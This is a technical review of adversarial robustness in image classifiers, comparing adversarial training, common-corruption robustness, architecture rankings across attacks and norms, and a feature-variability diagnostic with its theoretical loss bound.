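Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, measured the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Fog changes an image by an average ℓ2 distance of 2.81 at its mildest and 10.20 at its severest, while the ℓ2 size of a perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is at most about 1.74. But the size of a corruption is a poor guide to how hard it is for a network. The severest brightness change is larger than the severest fog, at 12.95, yet their standard network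 was 93.3% accurate on brightness and 88.5% on fog over all severities.

Lying outside the budget doesn't doom an image, and for random noise there is a good reason to expect robustness to carry over. Ford and colleagues start from a linear classifier. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes an error with probability μ, the nearest error lies at an ℓ2 distance of

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.23. A typical noise perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 long, about 24 times as far, but it points in a random direction among 3,072 dimensions, so very little of it leads towards the decision boundary. If training doubled d, the error rate in the same noise would fall from 1 in 100 to about 2 in a million.

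Ford and colleagues found that real networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet roughly followed this relation, and that adversarial training improved accuracy in noise on CIFAR-10. Several published defences that only masked their gradients did not improve accuracy in noise, so testing in noise is a quick check for masking. The argument doesn't extend to fog, because fog changes neighbouring pixels together and much of that change may point towards the decision boundary.

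### Fine detail and broad patterns

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture and carry its broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Noise has a much larger share of its energy at high frequencies than photographs do. Blur removes high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes act mostly on low ones.

Yin and colleagues used spatial frequency to explain why adversarial training helps with some corruptions and hurts with others. PGD perturbations of a standard network are spread over all frequencies, while photographs are concentrated in the low ones, so the perturbations mainly damage fine detail. A network trained on them learns to rely less on detail and more on broad patterns, so it should cope better with noise and blur but worse with fog and contrast changes.

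One study compared four versions of a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10-C. One version was trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and another used a low-pass filter to remove high frequencies from every input image.

| Test | Standard | Adversarial | Noise-trained | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.26% | 87.25% | 93.69% | 92.35% |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 82.75% | 92.33% | 74.47% |
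| Glass blur | 56.77% | 80.17% | 80.46% | 87.70% |
| Pixelation | 73.17% | 85.31% | 89.83% | 91.56% |
| Brightness | 94.93% | 87.05% | 92.44% | 89.96% |
| Fog | 89.97% | 72.63% | 71.94% | 81.91% |
| Contrast | 82.25% | 77.00% | 57.03% | 69.17% |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.28% | 80.95% | 82.92% | 82.99% |

The low-pass network is the best evidence for the account. It had no adversarial training, yet removing fine detail was enough to reproduce the gains on noise and blur and the losses on fog and contrast. Yin and colleagues also added noise with a fixed L2 norm in chosen frequency bands. The standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one in the lowest band, but far more at high frequencies.

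Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by nine points, which explains part of the loss on corrupted images. Fog was the only one of the 15 corruptions on which accuracy fell by more. On images with altered contrast, accuracy fell by five points in Yin and colleagues' test, but Ford and colleagues measured a fall from 85.7% to 55.3% at the highest severity. The two groups probably tested on different versions of the corruption, because Ford and colleagues' standard network did better on the severest contrast change than Yin and colleagues' did on average.

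Frequency alone does not explain which corruptions a network can handle. Yin and colleagues trained a network on low-frequency noise matched to the frequency profile of fog. If frequency were all that mattered, this should have helped with fog, but accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not low frequencies, which hold most of the information in a photograph.

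Another part of the explanation may be that adversarial training teaches networks not to rely on faint edges. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can darken the bright side of an edge by 8 levels and brighten the dark side by 8, which erases any difference of up to 16 levels. A network trained to withstand this can't depend on edges fainter than that. If haze cuts contrast to a fifth, an edge of 60 levels becomes one of 12, which the network has learned not to use. If this explanation is right, the loss of accuracy should grow with the attack budget used in training.

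### How the training budget changes the result

They do grow. Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of ℓ2 budgets and tested each on every corruption:

| Test | Standard | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 84.4% | 86.9% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
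| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| All 15 corruptions | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Average accuracy is highest at a budget of 0.1, a fifth of the usual ℓ2 budget. Under ℓ∞, training at 1/255 gave 82.7%, while the usual 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly below standard training. Kireev and colleagues argue that earlier papers found adversarial training useless against corruptions because they tested published networks without adjusting the budget. Their argument is convincing for the CIFAR-10 average. But every budget in the table lowers accuracy on both fog and contrast, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet the best budget raised average accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%.

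Training on random noise can make a network overfit to the noise level, much like the epsilon overfitting seen with FGSM. Kireev and colleagues trained a network only on images with noise of σ = 0.05, and its loss was lowest at almost exactly that level and higher on cleaner images. Their best version, which left half of each batch clean, reached 85.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 80.5% for the best version trained only on noisy images.

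For anyone who selects networks by PGD accuracy, the most worrying figures come from Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They trained ResNet-18 against PGD at budgets up to 12/255:

| Training budget | 20-step PGD at 8/255 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 19.37% | 81.97% |
| 4/255 | 36.20% | 80.19% |
| 8/255 | 48.77% | 75.46% |
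| 12/255 | 52.53% | 69.37% |

The ranking under PGD is the exact reverse of the ranking on corruptions, so anyone choosing by PGD accuracy would pick the worst of the four for blurred or noisy photographs.

Whether adversarial training at 8/255 appears to help on CIFAR-10-C depends on the standard network used for comparison. Sridhar and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 had only 66.0% accuracy, so the 75.46% after adversarial training looks like a large gain. Kireev and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 had 74.6%, and training at the same budget looked slightly harmful. The two adversarially trained networks differ by less than two points, so most of the disagreement comes from the standard networks.

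### ImageNet and tests from 2025 and 2026

Results on the full ImageNet dataset have been worse. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, compared published networks on ImageNet-C. A ResNet-50 had 39.2% accuracy after standard training and 29.1% after adversarial training, and a ResNet-152 fell from 45.0% to 35.0%. Accuracy dropped most on the fog and contrast corruptions. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was also about 15 percentage points less accurate on clean images. Both versions kept roughly half of their clean accuracy under corruption, so a general loss of accuracy explains much of the drop.

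*Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that adversarial training cut errors under attack by 25% in relative terms, but raised errors on clean images by 54% and on ImageNet-C by 23%. The standard network did better on most corruptions and severities.

Training on one corruption doesn't reliably help with others either. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), fine-tuning a transformer on blurred or noisy images improved its performance on new images with the same kind of damage, but neither helped nor harmed it on the other kind. *AR2* (2025) describes a method that repairs a network for one corruption at a time. On the other ImageNet-C corruptions, the repaired networks' accuracy held or improved in 138 of 210 cases and fell in the other 72.

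### Corruption robustness is several properties

Jung and colleagues ranked the NAS-Bench-201 networks by their accuracy on each CIFAR-10-C corruption at the middle severity. They compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of network pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. The rankings were mostly uncorrelated, so an architecture that does well on one corruption may be mediocre on another.

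Architectures ranked differently on different corruptions, which makes it less surprising that their search on FGSM accuracy did not improve robustness to corruptions. These rankings cover only one severity and standard training and, like the correlations between attacks, include many poor networks.

Differences in frequency sensitivity are a likely cause. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured this sensitivity by splitting a network's input gradient into frequencies. The frequencies that mattered most depended on the architecture as well as the dataset and training method. Two cell designs could therefore rely on different frequencies and fail on different corruptions.

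These differences disappear in an average. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, the noise-trained and low-pass networks averaged 82.92% and 82.99%, but the first was 18 points better on shot noise, and the second was 10 points better on fog and 12 on contrast. Someone building a night camera should therefore choose a different network from someone building a car for a foggy coast, but they couldn't tell this from the averages.

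### When both kinds of robustness improve together

Some changes help with both attacks and corruptions, and a larger network is the clearest example. When Sridhar and colleagues trained at 8/255, WideResNet-28-10 beat the smaller ResNet-18 under PGD (53.72% against 48.77%) and on corruptions (76.68% against 75.46%). At 12/255 it still led under PGD but trailed by about a point on corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that larger versions of two network families had lower mCEs. For example, DenseNet-161 scored 66.4, while DenseNet-121 scored 73.4. The gap remained after they subtracted clean error, so the larger network's better clean accuracy doesn't fully explain it.

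More varied training images also help. AutoAugment trains on a mixture of image transformations that its designers tuned for clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast transformations and got 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and an mCE of 64, including 95% accuracy on both fog and contrast. They did not report its accuracy under attack. Rusak and colleagues tested accuracy under both corruptions and attacks. Fine-tuning on a mixture of clean images and strong Gaussian noise raised ImageNet-C accuracy from 39.2% to 49.4%, and accuracy under a very small ℓ∞ attack from 18.1% to 28.1%. Even with the noise corruptions excluded, ImageNet-C accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%.

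Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, tried to make the comparison fairer by adjusting every perturbation until it lowered a standard network's accuracy by ten points. Across five datasets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on naturally perturbed images, while training on elastic distortions, waves or occlusions improved accuracy on both natural and adversarial perturbations. But an attack that lowers a standard network's accuracy by only ten points is very weak, so these gains may not hold against attacks of normal strength.

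Scores for resistance to attacks and to common corruptions tend to rise together when a comparison mixes small and large networks, or poor and rich training data, because larger networks and richer data can improve both. This can make the two scores look interchangeable. When the networks are the same size and trained on the same data, the two scores can rank them in completely different orders, as Sridhar and colleagues' four ResNet-18s show.

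## Whether architecture rankings agree across attacks after adversarial training

When researchers adversarially train every candidate architecture before ranking them, the rankings agree closely across ℓ∞ attacks but often not across norms. Much of the evidence that architecture scores overfit to one attack comes from networks with standard training. PGD at the usual budget reduces such networks to almost zero accuracy, and nobody who expects an attack would deploy one. Their ranking under PGD therefore arguably matters little, and comparing architectures after adversarial training is arguably a fairer test.

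### The same search space after adversarial training

The most direct test comes from the NAS-RobBench-201 dataset, which Wu and colleagues built from their adversarially trained NAS-Bench-201 networks. They trained each network for 50 epochs at 8/255, then measured its accuracy under FGSM and 20-step PGD at both 3/255 and 8/255, and under AutoAttack at 8/255.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the rank correlation between FGSM and PGD accuracy was 0.998 after adversarial training, compared with 0.487 after standard training. Clean accuracy had a correlation of 0.989 with FGSM accuracy and 0.985 with PGD accuracy. The published correlations don't include AutoAttack.

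The rankings may agree so well because the networks lose a similar share of their clean accuracy under attack. Wu and colleagues list the most robust network for each number of deleted edges in the cell, from zero to four. Clean accuracy falls from 79.46% to 53.20% along this list, and PGD accuracy at 8/255 falls from 48.26% to 31.91%, but each of the five networks keeps about 60% of its clean accuracy under PGD. If all networks kept the same share, the rankings by clean accuracy and PGD accuracy would be identical. The gradient-free Square Attack puts the five in the same order as PGD at 3/255 and gives accuracies within about a point of PGD's, so gradient masking doesn't seem to explain the agreement.

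The choice of attack therefore made very little difference to a search's results. Wu and colleagues ran local search 100 times with each score and looked up the PGD accuracy of the chosen networks at 8/255. This accuracy averaged 48.1% for searches that used FGSM or PGD accuracy and 47.8% for searches that used clean accuracy, while the network with the best average robustness in the space had 48.2%. After standard training, the search that used FGSM accuracy fell more than ten points short under PGD, even at a much smaller budget. The search method mattered more. Random search reached at least 47.0%, but the networks found by AdvRush and DARTS had 33.0% and 21.3%.

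The dataset also shows which measurements on standard-trained networks predict robustness after adversarial training:

| Score after standard training | Rank correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy, 8/255 | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy, 8/255 | 0.382 |

The ranking under the strongest attack is the worst predictor, probably because accuracy under that attack is so low that the architectures are hard to rank. The FGSM ranking predicts well, but the ranking by clean accuracy predicts slightly better.

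Rankings on corrupted images also mostly agreed with the PGD ranking. At the highest severity, accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C had a correlation of at least 0.918 with PGD accuracy at 8/255. The exception was the contrast corruption, which washes out images. Its correlation was −0.574, so the networks that best resisted PGD tended to do worst on it. Sridhar and colleagues found that the corruption ranking of four ResNet-18s reversed their PGD ranking, but those networks shared one architecture and differed in training budget. When the budget is fixed and the architecture varies, most of that conflict disappears.

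These correlations probably overstate the agreement among good networks, because the space contains many weak designs that do badly on every test. Wu and colleagues note that the clean and robust rankings differ more near the top. All the attacks used the ℓ∞ norm, and every network had the same convolutional skeleton.

### Depth and width

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, varied the depth of WideResNet-34-10, which normally has three stages of five blocks each. They gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 against 10-step PGD at 8/255.

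Among networks with about 20 million parameters, accuracy under 20-step PGD varied by about six points depending on how the blocks were divided among the stages. The best network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last. It reached 54.03% with 22 million parameters, while the standard design reached 51.43% with 46 million and ranked 45th. Narrowing the last stage to 40% of its usual width worked equally well.

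Huang and colleagues explain this through the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a network's output can change with its input. For a network with random bell-curve weights, they proved that its expected value is at most the product, over all layers j, of

(√hⱼ₋₁ + √hⱼ) · σⱼ

where hⱼ is the width of layer j and σⱼ is the spread of its weights. Wider layers raise this bound, and extra layers usually do too. A larger network can fit the attacked training images better but may also react more strongly to small changes. Trained weights aren't random, so the bound is only suggestive, but the measured rate of change did fall when they shrank the last stage.

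They then enlarged the narrowed design to about 68 million parameters and compared it with a standard WideResNet of similar size. The table shows the narrowed design's lead in percentage points for four adversarial training methods. TRADES penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images, MART gives more weight to misclassified images, and RST adds 500,000 extra images.

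| Training method | Lead under 20-step PGD | Lead under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD training | 2.26 | 0.85 |
| TRADES | 1.65 | 1.63 |
| MART | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| RST | 0.95 | 0.60 |

After ordinary PGD training, more than half of the redesign's lead was specific to PGD, but after training with TRADES or MART, all or nearly all of it carried over to other attacks. The redesign seems to be a real but small improvement, since it does better in all eight comparisons.

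The same paper gives a rough idea of how much accuracy varies by chance. It reports the standard WideResNet-34-10 twice, with PGD accuracies of 51.43% and 52.04%, and the narrowed version twice, with 54.28% and 54.99%. If these are separate runs of the same recipe, accuracy can differ by 0.6 or 0.7 points without any change of architecture, and a single lead of 0.85 points is not much larger than that.

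### Convolution and attention

NAS-Bench-201 and WideResNets consist mainly of convolutions, which combine each pixel with its close neighbours. Attention layers, used in transformers, let distant parts of an image influence one another directly. *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 convolutional, attention-based and hybrid architectures. Each was trained on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255 with the same optimizer, image augmentation and number of epochs. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 columns below show accuracy under PGD with budgets of 1.5 and 40, and the last column is 100 minus mean corruption error.

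| Network | Type | ℓ∞ PGD | ℓ∞ AutoAttack | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | Convolution | 55.17% | 44.13% | 22.55% | 23.68% | 81.48 |
| ResNet | Convolution | 54.18% | 45.40% | 17.52% | 15.90% | 79.24 |
| VGG | Convolution | 50.87% | 41.66% | 26.78% | 31.48% | 75.85 |
| CoAtNet | Hybrid | 48.27% | 39.85% | 33.80% | 42.30% | 70.27 |
| PVTv2 | Attention | 46.48% | 38.18% | 35.77% | 46.14% | 69.12 |
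| ViT | Attention | 46.02% | 38.00% | 30.86% | 39.27% | 71.87 |
| CvT | Hybrid | 41.36% | 33.67% | 12.75% | 9.25% | 66.28 |

Across all 20 architectures, the published figures give these rank correlations with ℓ∞ PGD accuracy:

- ℓ∞ AutoAttack: 0.99
- CIFAR-10-C: 0.90
- ℓ2 PGD: −0.39
- ℓ1 PGD: −0.45

WideResNet ranked first in accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD. It also ranked first on corruptions and third under AutoAttack, but it fell to the bottom half under ℓ2 and ℓ1. ResNet fell from third under ℓ∞ PGD to 17th under ℓ2 and 18th under ℓ1, while PVTv2 rose from 13th to first under both. VGG and Swin stayed near the middle throughout, and CvT stayed near the bottom.

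Liu and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks tend to overfit to the attack used in training, and they credit attention layers for the transformers' better transfer. Their own experiments suggest that attention is only a small part of the explanation. They trained one version of CoAtNet with attention in the last three of its four stages and another with convolutions throughout. Union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every attack, was 14.32% for ResNet, 27.64% for the fully convolutional CoAtNet and 30.30% for the version with attention.

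Patch size had a much larger effect. A transformer cuts the image into square patches before its first attention layer. When Liu and colleagues reduced PVTv2's patches from four pixels wide to one, its ℓ∞ PGD accuracy rose from 46.48% to 54.59%, but its ℓ1 accuracy fell from 46.14% to 24.76%. This change moved PVTv2 most of the way towards ResNet's results, even though it kept its attention layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that small patches make a network focus on local texture, which helps it fit the perturbations used in training but not others.

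Their theoretical explanation is that attention produces sparser weights, meaning more values near zero, and that sparsity improves transfer. The measurements fit this only loosely. VGG had slightly denser weights than ResNet but a union accuracy 11 points higher, and a penalty that made ResNet's weights sparser raised its union accuracy by only about two points.

The comparison may also exaggerate the conflict between norms. The ℓ2 budget was three times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and Liu and colleagues tested ℓ2 and ℓ1 robustness only with PGD, which can miss many errors under those norms. Transformers are also hard to train on such small images. PVTv2 transferred best across norms with the larger patches, but it had also learned the basic task less well, with 75.99% clean accuracy compared with 87.50% for the smallest patches.

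### Larger images and pretrained networks

Architecture rankings also differ between norms when both networks learned the basic task well. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained two modern architectures, the convolutional ConvNeXt and the attention-based ViT, with the same recipe against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. They tested both with AutoAttack in all three norms. The versions below have about 88 million parameters each.

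| Network | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 75.90% | 56.14% | 49.12% | 23.34% |
| ViT-B | 76.30% | 54.66% | 56.30% | 32.06% |

ConvNeXt-B leads by 1.5 points under the norm used in training but trails by 7 and 9 points under the other two. The clean accuracies are almost equal and the attacks are strong, so neither poor training nor weak testing readily explains the reversal.

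*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) found much more agreement between tests. It covers 1,440 configurations, combining 40 pretrained networks with six small datasets, two adversarial losses and three fine-tuning methods. Training used ℓ∞ perturbations of size 4/255. The five tests were clean images, common corruptions and AutoAttack under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the average rank correlation between tests was 0.795. ConvNeXt-B with TRADES ranked first overall, and a convolutional network did best on every dataset.

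The 0.795 is weaker evidence of agreement across attacks than it appears, because it is an average of absolute correlations, in which −0.8 would count as much as 0.8. One of the five tests was clean accuracy, which involves no attack. The configurations also differed in loss, size and pretraining, which can raise or lower all the scores together. Agreement was weaker among smaller networks, falling from 0.850 for those with 80 to 90 million parameters to 0.681 for 25 to 30 million and 0.611 for 5 to 10 million.

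Even so, the guide is good evidence that convolutional networks need not fail under other norms. Liu and colleagues trained their ResNet from random weights on 32-pixel images, whereas ConvNeXt-B was pretrained on a large photo collection, and the researchers tuned its training settings separately. The guide is therefore more relevant than Liu and colleagues' results to practitioners fine-tuning a pretrained network.

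### Confounders in architecture comparisons

*Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) used ImageNet to compare 49 hand-designed architectures and about 1,200 from architecture searches. With a shared training recipe, convolutional networks did better on corruptions and transformers under strong attacks, though a shared recipe can favour the architectures it suits. These rankings come from standard training, because the researchers adversarially trained only a few of the networks.

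The corruption result depends heavily on the recipe. These scores are again 100 minus mean corruption error, for networks without adversarial training:

| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared recipe | 41.4 | 30.0 |
| Recipe tuned for transformers | not reported | 41.5 |
| Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K | 42.7 | 50.2 |

ResNet-50 leads by 11 points with the shared recipe, but ViT-B/16 catches up with a recipe that suits it and leads by more than 7 when both are pretrained on more data. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) also used a unified training setup but reached nearly the opposite conclusions. In that paper, convolutional networks matched transformers under attack once they were trained with parts of the transformers' recipe, while transformers did better on ImageNet-C.

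Adversarial training can affect some architectures more than others. In Tang and colleagues' tests, it lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.3% to 57.8% but ViT-B/16's only from 66.6% to 60.1%. It also made convolutional networks worse on ImageNet-C and transformers slightly better. Adversarial training may also change how depth affects robustness. Tang and colleagues found that a deeper last stage improved robustness to attacks in their searched networks, which had standard training, whereas Huang and colleagues found the reverse after adversarial training. The two groups used different datasets and networks, so training may not be the only reason for the difference.

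Parameter count is easier to control and seems to explain less. Liu and colleagues' ResNeXt and ViT both have between 9 and 10 million parameters, but their union accuracies were 12.18% and 29.24%. In Huang and colleagues' tests with ordinary PGD training, a 7-million-parameter DenseNet had 50.34% accuracy under AutoAttack and a 66-million-parameter WideResNet had 49.18%. Larger pretrained networks did consistently better in the 2025 guide, though, so comparisons between architectures still need to match size.

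The effect of pretraining on the rankings can depend on how long the networks are then fine-tuned. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, networks with adversarial pretraining took the top three places when fine-tuning lasted five epochs or changed only the final layer. When all the weights were trained for 50 epochs, the best of them ranked ninth.

Public rankings mix all these influences. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists two models from different papers that share the WideResNet-70-16 architecture but rank fifth and 43rd on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Robust networks are also difficult to compare with standard ones. *VanillaBench* (2026) looked for the clean accuracy of a standard-trained counterpart for each of 186 robust models and found an exact architectural match for only 90.

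Confirming a small lead also requires repeated training runs, which take a lot of compute. *Auto-ART* reports its results over five random seeds, but the seeds change only the sample of test images and the starting points of the attacks. The reported spread therefore leaves out the variation from retraining the same architecture.

### How much is due to architecture and how much to training

The disagreement between FGSM and PGD rankings in NAS-Bench-201 is mostly due to training, since adversarial training removed it without changing any architecture. Disagreement between norms has no such simple division. Singh and colleagues show this with the stem, the first few layers of a network. ConvNeXt's usual stem cuts the image into separate 4-pixel patches, and they replaced it with two overlapping convolutions, which hardly changed the network's size. They then improved the training one step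 at a time:

| Training of ConvNeXt-T | ℓ∞, patch stem | ℓ∞, convolutional stem | ℓ2, patch stem | ℓ2, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 37.1% | 37.6% | 28.9% | 40.2% |
| After clean pretraining | 41.6% | 42.2% | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| With heavy augmentation added | 46.5% | 47.5% | 38.1% | 47.8% |
| With 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6% | 49.5% | 38.0% | 48.4% |

The new stem adds 11 points under ℓ2 when training starts from random weights, nothing after clean pretraining, and about 10 points once heavy augmentation is added. Pretraining alone adds 13.5 points to the version with the patch stem and about 2 to the version with the new stem. Because the effects of architecture and training depend on each other, neither accounts for a fixed share of the failure.

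Under ℓ∞, the new stem raises accuracy by at most a point, which is close to the variation that Huang and colleagues' repeated results suggest. A search that scored both stems by ℓ∞ accuracy could easily pick the old one by chance and, with three of the four training recipes, lose about ten points of accuracy under ℓ2.

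## Feature variability across perturbations as a diagnostic

A designer who selects networks by their accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks can't test every candidate under every other kind of perturbation, so a warning sign inside the network would be useful. A network computes features, which are intermediate numbers that later layers use to classify the image. If the features hardly change under FGSM but change a lot under blur, the network may have overfitted to FGSM.

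### Measuring the spread

The measurement takes four steps:

1. Make several versions of each test image, such as the original, an FGSM version and a blurred version.
2. Run every version through the network and record the features at one chosen layer.
3. For each image and each feature, compute the standard deviation of the readings across the versions.
4. Average the standard deviations over features and images.

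If a feature reads z₁, …, z_K under K conditions and the mean reading is z̄, its spread is

√[ ((z₁ − z̄)² + … + (z_K − z̄)²) / K ]

Suppose two networks each have one feature, and both answer "cat" when it exceeds 0.5. For a photograph of a cat the readings are:

| Network | Clean | FGSM | Blur | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

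Both networks classify the FGSM image correctly, A by the wider margin. But A mislabels the blurred image, and A's spread is about seven times B's.

The warning appears only because the perturbations include blur. Over the clean and FGSM versions alone, the standard deviation is 0.01 for A and 0.025 for B, so A would look steadier. Someone with labelled, blurred images could instead measure accuracy on them directly. The standard deviation is more useful when labels are missing, or when the features have started to drift but not far enough to cause errors.

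### The 18-condition experiment

Ha, Kim and Hwang tried this measurement in *Generalizable Lightweight Proxy for Robust NAS against Diverse Perturbations*. From a pool of 300 networks, they took the one with the highest FGSM accuracy, the one with the highest PGD accuracy, and the one picked by their zero-cost proxy, CRoZe. CRoZe scores untrained networks partly on how similar their features are for clean and perturbed images. They recorded each network's features under 18 conditions: clean images, FGSM, PGD and 15 common corruptions.

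The proxy's pick had the smallest feature standard deviation under both standard and adversarial training. The PGD winner's features varied 2.48 times as much, which Ha and colleagues interpret as a higher risk of overfitting to specific perturbations. They report only this ratio and don't specify which training regime, layer or feature scaling it applies to.

The result comes from three networks per regime and is partly circular, because a proxy that rewards similar features should tend to pick a network with similar features. The comparison also omits the three networks' accuracies on the 15 corruptions, so it doesn't establish that the PGD winner did worse on them. A stronger test would compute the spread for all 300 networks and check whether, among networks with similar clean accuracy, it predicts accuracy on perturbations outside the list.

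The choice of conditions also affects what the ratio means, because a standard deviation depends on the distances between all pairs of readings. Eighteen conditions form 153 pairs, of which 105 pair one corruption with another and only 33 involve an attack. A large spread across these conditions therefore mostly reflects features that differ from one corruption to the next.

Ha and colleagues made a second comparison with more networks. They took the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring of 300 NAS-Bench-201 networks according to the proxy, leaving out networks with very low robust accuracy. After full training, the top five had similar features for clean and perturbed images and the bottom five did not. These are their average accuracies after standard training, with the share of clean accuracy that each group kept:

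| Test | Top five | Bottom five | Share kept, top | Share kept, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 89.62% | 61.34% | | |
| Corruptions | 77.68% | 49.13% | 87% | 80% |
| FGSM | 61.08% | 17.01% | 68% | 28% |
| PGD | 26.09% | 19.35% | 29% | 32% |

Elsewhere in the paper, FGSM has a budget of 8/255 and PGD only 1/255, so the rows for the two attacks may not be comparable. Within each row, the networks with steadier features were more accurate, but they were also 28 points more accurate on clean images. Under PGD they kept a slightly smaller share of their clean accuracy than the bottom five did, so steadier features were associated with better networks in general but not with any special resistance to PGD.

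Feature similarity was also a modest predictor on its own. Measured on untrained NAS-Bench-201 networks, it had a rank correlation of 0.718 with clean accuracy after standard training, 0.701 with FGSM accuracy and 0.341 with accuracy on corruptions. Removing it from the full proxy changed these correlations by only 0.001, although including it helped in the larger DARTS space. An untrained network is a harder test of the measure than a trained one.

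### A bound on the loss under unseen attacks

There is a theoretical reason to expect steady features to help. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, considered a network trained against one perturbation set, the source S, and attacked with a larger set, the target T, which contains S. They split the network into a feature extractor h and a classifier g that turns features into output scores. The variation of h over a perturbation set N is

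V(h, N) = the average over images x of [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

For each image, this takes the two allowed versions whose features lie furthest apart and measures the distance between them.

The theorem needs two Lipschitz constants. Let σ be the largest factor by which g can stretch the distance between two feature vectors, and let ρ be the largest rate at which the loss can change with the output scores. If L_S and L_T are the average worst-case losses over the two sets, then

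L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

For the proof, take one image and let x₁ be its highest-loss version in T and x₂ its highest-loss version in S.

1. The difference between the two losses is at most ρ times the distance between the output scores for x₁ and x₂.
2. That distance is at most σ times the distance between h(x₁) and h(x₂).
3. Since T contains S, both x₁ and x₂ belong to T, so the distance between their features can't exceed the largest distance between any two versions in T.
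4. Averaging over images gives the theorem.

With ρ = 1.4, σ = 2 and a variation of 0.1, for example, the larger set can raise the average loss by at most 0.28.

This bound doesn't depend on the source, so it stays above zero even when S and T are the same set and the true gap is zero. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal also prove a tighter version, which uses the largest feature distance from any point in T to its nearest point in S. On this account, an unseen attack is dangerous if it can move the features far from anything that training covered.

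### From the known attack to the unknown one

A designer who doesn't know T can't compute V(h, T). Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal therefore introduce an expansion function s, which converts variation over the source into a limit on variation over the target:

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h in the chosen family

The function must increase with its input, never return less than its input, and approach zero as the input does. If such a function exists, reducing variation over S also lowers the upper bound on the loss under T.

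Sometimes no function can turn feature variation over S into useful information about T. For example, if S contains only the clean image, every network has zero variation over S, including networks whose features change greatly after a tiny perturbation.

The easiest case is linear features under ℓ2, where doubling the radius of the ball doubles the largest distance between features, so s(v) = 2v. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal proved that linear features also have a linear expansion function when the target adds a ball in a different norm, if the ratio between the weight matrix's largest and smallest singular values is bounded. For a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ2 at 0.5, adding ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 gives a slope of about 3.5 times the bound on that ratio. The factor of 3.5 is the ℓ2 length of a corner perturbation, 1.74, divided by the training radius of 0.5.

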